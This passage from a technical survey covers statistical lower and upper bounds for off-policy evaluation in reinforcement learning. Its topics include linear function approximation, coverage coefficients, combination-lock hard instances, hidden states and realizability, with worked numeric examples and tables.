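In *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2021) later replaced the worst-case variance in the upper bound with the actual variance. They estimate the variance of the next-state value and give noisy transitions less weight in the regression. For linear MDPs whose kernel changes from step to step, this gives a tighter error bound than fitted Q-iteration with equal weights. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in the features, which implies closure for every policy. Min and colleagues describe Duan and Wang's lower bound as covering a subclass of these models, because of the conditions on $M$.

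*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) proves a Cramér–Rao bound for the linear model and shows that fitted Q-iteration attains it asymptotically. The bound depends on the number of features, whereas Jiang and Li's earlier bound for finite tables depends on the numbers of states and actions. Kallus and Uehara's efficiency bound doesn't apply directly because it doesn't account for closure. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the bound, and the result that fitted Q-iteration attains it, to smooth nonlinear function classes. Both papers give the exact limiting variance, which Duan and Wang's theorem does not, but their bounds hold only for unbiased estimators.

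### Coverage without closure

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, drop the closure assumption. They require only that the target policy's own Q-function be linear in bounded features, an assumption called realizability, and that two matrices be invertible. One is $\Sigma$. The other is

$$A=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a'))^\top\big],$$

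where $a'$ is the target policy's action in the next state. Rewards are discounted, and the log consists of $N$ independent transitions.

Their estimator is LSTDQ, a least-squares form of temporal difference learning. Since $Q^\pi=\phi^\top\theta$ satisfies $A\theta=\mathbb E[\phi(s,a)\,r]$, the method replaces both expectations with averages over the log and solves for $\theta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, its error is at most of order

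$$\frac1{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\log(1/\delta)}N},$$

$$C_\phi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$. Here $\phi_0$ is the target policy's mean feature vector at the start. Amortila and colleagues call $C_\phi$ the feature-dynamics coverage, and a smaller value means better coverage.

The name comes from another way of computing $C_\phi$. Let $B$ be the matrix fitted by linear regression on the data to predict the next features from the current ones. Let $\bar\phi$ be the discounted average of $\phi_0, B\phi_0, B^2\phi_0, \dots$, with weights that sum to 1. Then $C_\phi=\bar\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi$. The formula requires every eigenvalue of $B$ to be smaller than $1/\gamma$ in absolute value, since otherwise the average may diverge.

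When closure holds, $B$ predicts the expected next features exactly, and $\bar\phi$ is the target policy's true mean feature vector under its discounted occupancy. $C_\phi$ is then one plus the restricted chi-square divergence for that occupancy. The discounted version of Duan and Wang's theorem has a floor of

$$\frac{\sqrt c}{24}\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi}N},$$

so the 2020 lower bound and the 2026 upper bound have the same leading dependence on coverage, apart from $\sqrt c$ and the confidence term.

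Without closure, $B$ is only an approximation, and $C_\phi$ measures coverage along the path that the approximation predicts. With a single feature, for instance, $B$ is a number and

$$C_\phi=\Big(\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma B}\Big)^2\frac{\phi_0^2}{\Sigma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, raising $B$ from 1 to 1.1 multiplies $C_\phi$ by 100 and the error bound by 10. Closure rules out $B=1.1$ because it keeps the eigenvalues of $B$ at most 1 in absolute value.

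$C_\phi$ also applies to models that group similar states, where it compares the data with the target policy's occupancy in the simplified MDP whose states are the groups. In a finite table without grouping, it is the sum of each squared target occupancy divided by the corresponding data occupancy.

Amortila and colleagues find a new case in which coverage is good. If the features include a constant, the eigenvalue condition holds, and the logged pairs and their successors both have mean feature vector $\phi_0$, then $C_\phi$ is at most 1. Earlier conditions for this compared whole distributions instead of means. Amortila and colleagues also show that $C_\phi$ can be arbitrarily smaller than the corresponding factor in a 2023 analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, which treats the starting features and the stability of the dynamics separately.

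The faster-shrinking terms, and the sample size above which the bound holds, may still depend on $d$ and on how close $A$ is to being singular. A second version of the bound has no faster-shrinking terms and uses coverage computed from the logged data. It replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $d+\log(1/\delta)$, but it holds for all starting distributions at once.

Every instance that satisfies closure is also realizable, so Duan and Wang's lower bound also applies to estimators designed for all realizable instances. This does not show that $C_\phi$ determines the unavoidable error at instances without closure. Amortila and colleagues support the tightness of their bound by comparing it with known results for linear regression (the case $\gamma=0$) and for models with closure.

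Their result also doesn't show that realizability is sufficient by itself, since $C_\phi$ can be very large even when the log contains every relevant state-action pair. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that good data coverage and linear Q-functions for every policy do not together guarantee efficient evaluation.

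## Errors that remain when the data miss what matters

The error floors derived so far shrink as the log grows, because a larger log can reveal smaller differences between kernels, but only for transitions that the log contains. Suppose the target policy takes an action in a state where the behaviour policy never takes it. Changing only that state-action pair's transition probabilities can change the target policy's value a lot. The expected number of logged visits to the pair is zero, so by the KL chain rule the change adds nothing to the divergence between the two data laws. Their TV distance is therefore 0, and the two-point lower bound on the error is $\Delta/2$ at every $N$.

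Suppose the clinic's doctors had only ever given the standard drug. If the intensive course cures with probability $q$ each month, the target policy is worth $3q-q^2$ healthy months over three months, which is 0 at $q=0$ and 2 at $q=1$. Any set of records is equally likely in both cases, so every estimator has an expected error of at least one healthy month in one of them, however many patients the clinic has. Only outside knowledge can lower this bound. For example, if a trial elsewhere had shown that $q$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, comparing those two endpoints would give a lower bound of 0.095 healthy months.

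Statisticians say that the value is not identified when two instances have the same data law but different values. Unlike sampling error, the resulting error remains however long the log is. If the doctors had given the intensive course to one ill patient in a thousand, the clinic would need a very long log, but its error floor would eventually fall as $1/\sqrt N$.

A failure of identification can also be hard to notice in the output. Every patient in the standard-drug records has an importance-sampling weight of zero, so the estimate is 0 whatever the log contains, and a confidence interval based on the spread of the weighted outcomes would have zero width.

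### A log that covers part of the path

Usually the log misses only some of the pairs that the target policy visits. Yin and Wang bounded the resulting error in their 2021 work on offline policy learning. They replace the true MDP with a pessimistic copy, in which every uncovered pair pays nothing and leads to a state that pays nothing for the rest of the episode. Let $v^\dagger$ be the target policy's value in the copy, and let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy first reaches an uncovered pair at step $t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value satisfies

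$$v^\dagger\ \le\ v\ \le\ v^\dagger+\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,e_t.$$

The sum is the expected number of steps remaining when the policy first leaves the covered pairs, including the step on which it leaves. Both $v^\dagger$ and $e_t$ depend only on transitions at covered pairs, so a large enough log determines them. But the width of the interval does not shrink as $N$ grows. In Yin and Wang's bound for policy learning, the same sum, computed for the best policy, remains as a constant after the sampling error vanishes.

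Suppose that the doctors give the intensive course only in the first month, and that cure rates may differ between months. Half the patients are still ill in the second month, when the target policy takes an action the data don't cover with two months left. The range of possible values therefore has width $0.5\times2=1$. Patients cured in the first month contribute $0.5\times2=1$ healthy month to the average, so the value lies between 1 and 2.

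The clinic can narrow this range because it knows the rewards. A patient who is ill in the second month earns 0 that month, so only the third month is uncertain and the value lies between 1 and 1.5. Both ends are possible, so the worst-case error of any estimate is at least 0.25. If the clinic also knows that the cure rate is the same every month, the first-month records identify it, and only sampling error remains.

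### An exact sequence of 20 actions

At realistic sample sizes, very rare coverage can be as bad as none. For example, suppose each episode has 20 steps with two actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions avoids a dead end with no reward. After that sequence, the process moves to a state with reward 1 in instance $M$ and to a state with reward 0 in $M'$. All other transitions are the same. The target policy plays the sequence, so $v=1$ and $v'=0$, while the behaviour policy chooses every action by tossing a fair coin.

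An episode contains the sequence with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in 1.05 million. A log without the sequence is equally probable in both instances, and a log with it identifies the instance. TV is therefore exactly the probability that the log contains the sequence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=1-(1-2^{-20})^K.$$

With 10,000 episodes this is about 0.0095, so every estimator has an expected error of at least $\tfrac12\times0.9905\approx0.495$ in one of the two instances. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers ½ has an error of 0.5, so the log's 200,000 transitions can reduce the worst-case error by at most 1%.

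| Episodes | Chance that the log contains the sequence | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.495 |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.455 |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 0.193 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.00004 |

The error floor collapses after a few million episodes because a single occurrence of the last transition is enough to tell the models apart. If that transition instead led to the rewarding state with an unknown probability near ½, each occurrence would give only as much information as one coin toss. A standard error of 0.05 would then require 100 occurrences, or about 105 million episodes. The error would fall at the usual $1/\sqrt K$ rate, but with a huge constant.

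Importance sampling is unbiased here but does worse than guessing. Each occurrence of the sequence in a log of 10,000 episodes adds $2^{20}/10{,}000\approx105$ to the estimate. If the true value is 1, the estimate is 0 in 99% of logs and at least 105 in the rest. Its expected absolute error is then about 1.98.

### Collecting data without knowing the target policy

*The Curse of Working with Policy-induced Data in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that no other fixed logging policy avoids the problem that uniformly random logging has in this example. The task in that paper is to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, using a logging policy chosen without any knowledge of the MDP.

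Their two hard instances are again combination locks, now with $S$ states and $A$ actions. In each state, the correct action is the one the logging policy takes least often, so the policy takes it with probability at most $1/A$. An episode of $H$ steps therefore opens the lock with probability at most $A^{-H}$. The two instances have the same transitions, but the final reward is normal with variance 1 and mean $2\varepsilon$ in one and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other. Each opening adds $8\varepsilon^2$ to the KL divergence, so $K$ episodes add at most $8K\varepsilon^2/A^H$.

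A learner must decide whether to open the lock, and either decision is wrong in one instance. By the exponential form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, it fails with probability at least $\tfrac14\exp(-8K\varepsilon^2/A^H)$ in one of them. Keeping the failure probability below $\delta$ therefore requires more than

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{8\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac1{4\delta}$$

episodes. The number of states appears because the lock needs a new state for each correct action and one more for the dead end. With 2 actions, 20 steps, at least 21 states, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 21 million episodes.

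For discounted rewards, the exponent is $\min(S-1,H_\gamma+1)$, where $H_\gamma$ is $\log(1/2\varepsilon)/\log(1/\gamma)$ rounded down. $H_\gamma$ is roughly the number of steps after which discounting reduces a reward of 1 to $2\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $H_\gamma$ is 15, so the exponent is at most 16.

The same pair of instances also limits policy evaluation. The policy that opens the lock is worth $2\varepsilon$ in one instance and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other. If the number of episodes does not exceed the bound above, every estimator errs by at least $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$ in at least one of the two instances. Xiao and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 remark by Li, Munos and Szepesvári, made without a formal proof, that evaluation can take exponentially many episodes.

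Data collection takes exponentially many episodes when it has to prepare for every possible target policy at once. If the data collectors know the target policy, they can run it or something close to it. A behaviour policy that takes the target's action with probability 0.9 at each step completes the 20-step sequence in 12% of episodes. Starting from a logging policy whose value is merely near the best does not help, because a policy that never opens the lock earns 0, which is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best value, and halving that shortfall still takes exponentially many episodes.

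Adapting to the data helps. In the 20-step example, each wrong action reveals the right one for that state, so a learner that changes its policy between episodes completes the sequence within 21 episodes. A simulator that samples state-action pairs directly also avoids the problem, because the last correct action is one of only 40 pairs along the sequence.

Xiao and colleagues also prove an upper bound for discounted rewards. The plug-in method finds a policy with error of order $\varepsilon$ from

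$$\frac{S^3A^{\min(H,S)+2}}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is a longer effective horizon than $H_\gamma$: at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 49 steps instead of 15. With few states, the exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ by only 3, but with many states the gap is much wider. The logging policy picks one deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. An earlier version of the paper, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), stated the result for a policy that picks every action at random, but the argument contained an error.

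A process with two states shows how picking each action at random differs from picking a deterministic policy at random. One action keeps the process in the first state, and the other sends it to the second state for good. A policy that picks every action at random stays in the first state for 20 steps about once in a million episodes. If a deterministic policy is instead drawn at random for each episode, the process stays there in half of them. Xiao and colleagues left open whether picking every action at random could achieve the same upper bound.

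No number of episodes guarantees an accurate estimate of the long-run average reward. Suppose opening the lock leads to a rewarding state with probability $p$ and otherwise back to the start. A policy that always plays the correct sequence eventually reaches the rewarding state, so its long-run average doesn't depend on $p$. But for any fixed number of episodes, $p$ can be so small that the log almost certainly doesn't include that state. Each instance with $p>0$ is identified if the behaviour policy can open the lock, but the minimax risk over the class does not fall to zero as the number of episodes grows.

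### Hidden states

Partial observation makes the data less informative even if the behaviour policy takes every action often. Hu and Wager study partially observed MDPs, in which part of the state is missing from the log. For example, a health app may not record a user's mood, which affects how the user responds to a prompt. They aim to estimate the target policy's long-run average outcome from one trajectory of $T$ steps.

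The analysis assumes that the target policy's probability for any action is at most $e^\zeta$ times the behaviour policy's. It also assumes that the process has a mixing time of at most $t_0$, which means that the effect of the starting state is multiplied by at most $e^{-1/t_0}$ at each step.

Both instances in their hard pair have the same transitions. A hidden level starts at the bottom and can rise at most $\ell$ steps. Each treatment raises the level by one step, or keeps it at the top if it is already there, with probability $e^{-1/t_0}$ and otherwise resets it to the bottom. Withholding treatment always resets it. The target policy always treats, while the behaviour policy treats with probability $e^{-\zeta}$. Outcomes are normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Their mean is zero below the top level, and at the top level it is $+b$ in one instance and $-b$ in the other.

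Under the target policy, the process is at the top a fraction $e^{-\ell/t_0}$ of the time, so the value gap is $2b\,e^{-\ell/t_0}$. If the log recorded the level, the KL divergence would be

$$\frac{2Tb^2}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-\ell(\zeta+1/t_0)}.$$

But the analyst sees only treatments and outcomes. A run of $\ell$ treatments precedes a fraction $e^{-\ell\zeta}$ of the outcomes, and even then the process is at the top with probability only $e^{-\ell/t_0}$. The average outcome after such a run is therefore $\pm b\,e^{-\ell/t_0}$, and KL depends on the square of this shift. For large $T$, Hu and Wager bound the divergence by

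$$\frac{2Tb^2}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-\ell(\zeta+2/t_0)}.$$

It remains to choose $b$ and $\ell$. With KL held at 1, a longer climb allows a larger $b$, and the value gap grows until $b$ reaches the largest mean outcome that the class allows. The best $\ell$ is of order $\frac{t_0}{t_0\zeta+2}\log T$, which gives a floor on the root-mean-square error of order

$$T^{-1/(t_0\zeta+2)}.$$

For comparison, Hu and Wager find the minimax rate for a class of fully observed MDPs that includes their example with the level visible. In this class, the process has at least a certain probability of returning to a fixed reset state from any state. The minimax error is of order $T^{-1/(t_0\zeta+1)}$ when $t_0\zeta>1$, and $T^{-1/2}$ otherwise. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error when the behaviour policy treats half the time.

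| Mixing time $t_0$ | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6.5 times |
| 2 | 5.2 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 22 times | 44 times |
| 10 | 244 times | 488 times |

Even with a visible state, slow mixing makes the rate worse than $1/\sqrt T$. The class allows climbs of any length, so the target policy can visit the top level arbitrarily more often than the behaviour policy does. Results that guarantee $1/\sqrt T$ assume a limit on the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies.

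Hu and Wager's estimator achieves the hidden-state rate. It uses importance sampling, weighting each outcome by the action ratios from only the current step and the previous $k$ steps. Ignoring earlier actions causes a bias of order $e^{-k/t_0}$, and the variance is of order $e^{\zeta k}/T$. The best $k$ is again of order $\frac{t_0}{t_0\zeta+2}\log T$, so the estimator uses about as many past steps as the climb in the hard pair takes.

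Choosing $k$ this way requires the mixing time, which analysts rarely know. Hu and Wager therefore also test Lepski's method, which compares confidence intervals for different values of $k$ and selects the smallest $k$ whose interval is consistent with those for all larger values. In simulations with 300 steps per person, the best $k$ rose from 3 to 5 as the number of people grew from 100 to 900. Lepski's method came close to the lowest achievable error.

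### What coverage assumptions cost

Bounding the occupancy ratio restores the usual rate in a finite MDP, although the same condition can fail to be enough when an estimator must rely on a restricted class of value functions. Suppose the target policy's occupancy is at most $C$ times the behaviour policy's at every step, state and action. The plug-in estimator's variance was $\sum_x d(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x(V)/(Nw(x))$ to first order. In a log of $K$ episodes, $d(x)/(Nw(x))$ is at most $C/K$, so

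$$\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2}{Nw(x)}\mathrm{Var}_x(V)\ \le\ \frac CK\sum_xd(x)\,\mathrm{Var}_x(V)\ \le\ \frac CK\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\text{total reward}).$$

To first order, $K$ logged episodes are at least as informative as $K/C$ episodes of the target policy. In the original clinic, $C$ is 5, so data from 100 patients are at least as informative as data from 20 treated under the target policy. This gives an upper bound of 0.185 on the standard error, close to the actual 0.181. In the 20-step example, $C$ is $2^{20}$, and 10,000 logged episodes are about as informative as a hundredth of one target-policy episode.

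A stronger assumption is that the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair with probability at least $d_m$ at every step. This implies $C\le1/d_m$ for every target policy, so the same log can be used to evaluate all of them. But $d_m$ is zero if any state is unreachable, even though no policy's value depends on such a state. Assuming a positive $d_m$ also doesn't remove the combination lock's exponential sample requirement, because $1/d_m$ is then exponential in the horizon. Xiao and colleagues object that bounds in terms of $d_m$ don't show how to choose a logging policy that makes it large.

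| Assumption | Data needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Occupancy ratio at most $C$ | $CH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Every pair has probability at least $d_m$ at every step | $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes |
| Action ratio at most $e^\zeta$ at each of $H$ steps | Up to $e^{\zeta H}H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Action ratio at most $e^\zeta$, mixing time $t_0$, visible state with resets | $\varepsilon^{-\max(2,\,t_0\zeta+1)}$ steps |
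| Action ratio at most $e^\zeta$, mixing time $t_0$, hidden state | $\varepsilon^{-(t_0\zeta+2)}$ steps |

An analyst who knows the behaviour policy can check the action ratio before collecting any data. The occupancy ratio is harder to check because it depends on the unknown kernel. A pair missing from the log may have probability zero under the behaviour policy, or it may just be rare. Yin and Wang show that a log contains every covered pair with high probability once $K$ is somewhat larger than $1/\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the smallest nonzero visiting probability. But $\bar d$ is unknown, so the analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether the log is long enough.

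## When the value function must come from a given class

In a finite MDP, a bounded occupancy ratio makes accurate evaluation possible, but the plug-in estimator still needs repeated visits to the states that matter. Such visits are rare in a large state space, so analysts choose a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, and look for the one that best fits the data. The mildest assumption about such a class is realizability, which means that the class contains the target policy's true Q-function.

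In supervised learning, the task of predicting a label from inputs, the number of examples needed grows with $\log|\mathcal F|$, regardless of how many inputs are possible. By analogy, one might hope to evaluate a policy from a log whose length is polynomial in $\log|\mathcal F|$, the horizon $H$, the occupancy ratio $C$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with no dependence on the number of states.

The analogy is imperfect because a labelled example contains a noisy observation of the function to be fitted, while a logged transition contains only a reward and a next state whose value is unknown. The obvious score for a candidate $f$, the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the reward plus $f$ at the next step, also penalizes $f$ for the randomness of the next state.

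Suppose a state leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, after which the good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0. With these values, the squared difference between a state's value and the reward plus the next state's value is 0.25 on every first transition and 0 on every second one, an average of 0.125. With the wrong values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is only 0.07, so they appear to fit better. Repeated visits to the same state would let the analyst estimate how much the randomness adds to the average and subtract it, but a log from a huge state space rarely contains repeated visits.

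A lower bound showing that no method can avoid this needs instances with good coverage whose value functions all belong to the same small class, but whose values cannot be determined from the logged data.

### From two instances to two families

Let $\mathcal M_1$ and $\mathcal M_2$ be two families of instances. The target policy is worth $v$ in every member of $\mathcal M_1$ and $v'$ in every member of $\mathcal M_2$. Average the data laws within each family:

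$$\bar P=\frac1{|\mathcal M_1|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_1}P_M,\qquad \bar P'=\frac1{|\mathcal M_2|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_2}P_M.$$

Then $\bar P$ is the distribution of a log from a randomly chosen member of $\mathcal M_1$. The mixture version of Le Cam's bound is

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M_1\cup\mathcal M_2}\mathbb E_M|\hat v(D)-v(M)|\ \ge\ \frac\Delta2\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(\bar P,\bar P')\big).$$

The proof adds one step to the two-point argument. The worst expected error within a family is at least the average expected error, which equals the expected error under $\bar P$ because all members share the value $v$. The two-point argument then applies to $\bar P$ and $\bar P'$.

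The TV between the averages can be small even when any two members are easy to tell apart. A test between two known members can use all their details, but in a test between the families, the member that produced the log is unknown. Averaging also makes the calculation harder. Under an averaged data law, one record about a state changes the probabilities of later records about the same state, so the KL chain rule no longer reduces to a sum over visit counts. Proofs instead rely on counting repeated states or computing a chi-square divergence.

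### Hidden labels and a collision count

Suppose each of a region's $m$ towns has a good hospital, which cures every patient, and a bad one, which cures nobody, but the analyst doesn't know which is which. Patients come from random towns. There are two families of models, each with $2^m$ members, one for every way of labelling the hospitals. The target policy always refers patients to the good hospital in their town in the first family, so its value is 1, and to the bad one in the second, so its value is 0. The log contains $n$ referrals, each showing the chosen hospital, and $n$ outcomes from randomly chosen hospitals, with nothing to link a referral to an outcome.

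Take one member from each family, and let their labels agree in a fraction $a$ of the towns. A referral distinguishes the two members if it comes from a town where the labels agree, because they send patients there to different hospitals. An outcome distinguishes them if it comes from a town where the labels differ. A log with $n$ records of each type therefore fails to distinguish them with probability $(a(1-a))^n\le4^{-n}$, which is less than one in a million for $n=10$.

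When the labels are unknown, only a town with both a referral and an outcome helps. In every other town, the recorded hospital is equally likely to be either one, and a recorded outcome is equally likely to be a cure or a failure, whichever family is true. A single shared town settles the matter. The TV between the averaged data laws is therefore exactly the probability of a shared town, about $1-e^{-n^2/m}$. For 10,000 towns:

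| Records of each type | TV between the averages | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| 30 | 0.086 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.184 |
| 300 | 0.9999 | 0.00006 |

As in the birthday problem, collisions become likely at around $\sqrt m$ records. But this example does not refute the hope that a sample size proportional to $\log|\mathcal F|$ is enough when the class is realizable. Each hospital's value is 1 or 0 depending on its label, so a realizable class needs $2^m$ functions, and $\log|\mathcal F|$ is about 6,900. A sample size proportional to that would be more than enough here. To refute the hope, an example needs hidden labels that change the transitions but not the value function.

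### Linear values and well-spread features

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves an earlier lower bound using only two instances. It assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features, with feature vectors of length at most 1. It also assumes that the log covers the features as evenly as possible, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix at each step is $1/d$, the largest value it can take. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares would be accurate if the horizon were 1.

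In their construction, each step has $k=d/2$ ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, which the log never contains. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for one of the two actions, divided by $\sqrt k$. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is $\sqrt k$ times that of an ordinary state where the policy takes that action. The same action leads from an ordinary state to the next step's special state and gives no reward before the last step. An ordinary state's value is therefore $\sqrt k$ times that of an ordinary state one step later, and these factors multiply to $k^{H/2}$ over the whole horizon.

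The two instances differ in the mean of a last-step reward of $\pm1$. The mean is 0 in the first instance and $k^{-H/2}$ in the second. Starting from the special state, every policy has value 0 in the first instance and 1 in the second. With $d = 8$ features and $H = 10$ steps, the mean rewards are 0 and 1/1,024, and the KL divergence reaches ½ only after about 1.05 million last-step records. Until then, every estimator errs by at least ½ with probability at least ¼ in one of the instances. In general, the number of last-step records needed is of order $(d/2)^H$.

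This hard pair has deterministic transitions and uncertain rewards. Wang and colleagues also give a version with random transitions and deterministic rewards, which shows that errors in estimated transitions can grow in the same way.

The error grows through extrapolation. Suppose the estimate for the next special state is too high by $e$. Regression then raises the estimates for all current ordinary states by $e$, which raises the estimate for the current special state by $\sqrt k\,e$. But an increase of $e$ in the next special state's true value would raise the current one's true value by only $e$. Duan and Wang's closure assumption rules out this mismatch. Without closure, Wang and colleagues bound the error of least-squares evaluation by an expression containing a product of $H$ factors, one per step. Each factor compares the features one step ahead with those in the log. In the hard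 instance a typical factor is about $d/2$, so the product is exponential in $H$.

Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) adapted the argument to discounted rewards in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the 2020 paper showed that, even with good feature coverage and unlimited data, it can be impossible to identify the best policy in an MDP with only two states.

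A single feature is enough to produce the same failure in evaluation. Suppose state A has reward 0 and leads to an absorbing state B with reward $r$ per step, where $r$ is 0 or 1. The values are $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ and $r/(1-\gamma)$, so they are linear in a feature equal to $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B. A log that contains only transitions from A has a positive feature covariance, $\gamma^2$, but no information about $r$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of A is 0 or 9, so the worst-case error is at least 4.5 at every sample size. The matrix that LSTDQ must invert is $\gamma(\gamma-\gamma\times1)=0$ here.

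### Realizability with bounded density ratios

In both constructions, the target policy visits states that the log never contains. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would be insufficient even without such gaps. They assumed concentrability, meaning that no policy's occupancy at any step exceeds $C$ times the frequency in the log. Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture using hidden labels that leave the value function unchanged.

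From the initial state, the target policy moves to a random state in a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. The states in this subset are reachable, and the rest are unreachable. A reachable state leads to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to Y, which gives no reward. An unreachable state leads to Z or to Y. The reward in Z gives every intermediate state the same value, so the choice of subset does not affect the value function.

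| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Logged intermediate transitions that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged intermediate transitions that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the target policy at $\gamma=0.9$ | 2.025 | 4.05 |

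The log covers all intermediate states evenly but never includes a transition that starts in Z, so the reward there cannot be learned from it. The overall shares of intermediate states that lead to X, Y and Z are the same in both families. Only states that appear more than once can help distinguish the families, for example when one record shows that a state is reachable and another shows where it leads.

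The class $\mathcal F$ needs only two functions, one for each family, and they are correct for every policy. Concentrability holds with $C=16$ because no policy can reach Z. Foster and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the averaged data distributions is at most ½ whenever $N\le(S-5)^{1/3}/20$, where $S$ is the number of states. The mixture bound then gives a lower bound of about 0.51 on the error at $\gamma=0.9$. Since $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample size that depends only on $C$, $\log|\mathcal F|$, the discount factor and the accuracy is enough.

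The constant is weak, since the lower bound needs about eight billion states to apply at 100 transitions. The exponent for this construction cannot exceed ½, because an estimator can use repeated states once $N$ reaches order $\sqrt S$. The required number of transitions still grows without limit as $S$ increases.

The difficulty comes from including unreachable states in the log, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, the share leading to X would give the value directly. Running the target policy would also solve the problem, in a number of episodes that does not depend on $S$.

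One might object that no real policy could produce a log of unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove another bound, for policy learning, in which the log comes from a mixture of states that policies do visit. They replace Z with further layers of the same structure, so that the process reaches the informative reward only with exponentially small probability. The requirement is then at least a constant times

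$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

for any $C\ge64$. At $C=64$ the middle term is only 4, so the bound matters only when coverage is much poorer or, equivalently, $C$ is in the hundreds.

### Merging the states that the class cannot separate

This log still contains only the first two steps of an episode, and Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories from one behaviour policy would help. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they don't help in the worst case. Their proof uses a measure of coverage that accounts for the function class.

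Suppose every function in $\mathcal F$ gives two states the same values, and the log almost never repeats a state. The analyst then has no way to learn whether the two states behave alike, and can do no better than to treat them as one. Merge all such states into groups. For a deterministic target policy $\pi$, the merged kernel averages the transitions out of group $\phi$ with weights from the log:

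$$\bar p(\phi'|\phi)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))\,p(\phi'|s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))},$$

where $\mu_h$ is the distribution of logged pairs at step $h$ and $p(\phi'|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is in $\phi'$. Let $\bar d_h$ be the target policy's occupancy under this merged kernel. The aggregated concentrability coefficient is

$$\bar C_\varepsilon=\max_h\ \max_{G:\ \bar d_h(G)\ge\varepsilon}\ \frac{\bar d_h(G)}{\mu_h(G,\pi)}.$$

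Here $G$ is any set of groups, and $\mu_h(G,\pi)$ is the probability that a logged pair has a state in $G$ and the action the target policy takes there. The condition $\bar d_h(G)\ge\varepsilon$ excludes sets too rare to affect the estimate.

Jia and colleagues turn any small model into a hard class of problems by replacing each state with very many copies. The functions in $\mathcal F$ cannot distinguish copies of the same state, and the same copy rarely appears twice in the log. Evaluating a policy to accuracy $\varepsilon$ then requires at least order $\bar C_\varepsilon/\varepsilon$ transitions, up to logarithmic factors, even though $\mathcal F$ has only two members and ordinary concentrability is unchanged up to a constant. They also prove an upper bound in terms of the aggregated coefficient.

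Merging states can give the model paths that the real process doesn't have. In their example, each step has three states, and the target policy's action leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where the process stays. From the third step on, the target policy is always in state 3, which the log covers well. The class cannot separate states 1 and 2, and nearly all logged visits to that pair are to state 1. In the merged model, the target policy's action therefore appears to lead from the pair back to itself with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$. After 20 steps, the target policy appears to be still in the pair with probability at least 3%, but the behaviour policy, which usually takes the other action, is there only about once in a million episodes.

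| Horizon | Largest ordinary ratio | Ratio in the merged model, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14,000 | 12 million |
| 40 | about 120,000 | 48 trillion |

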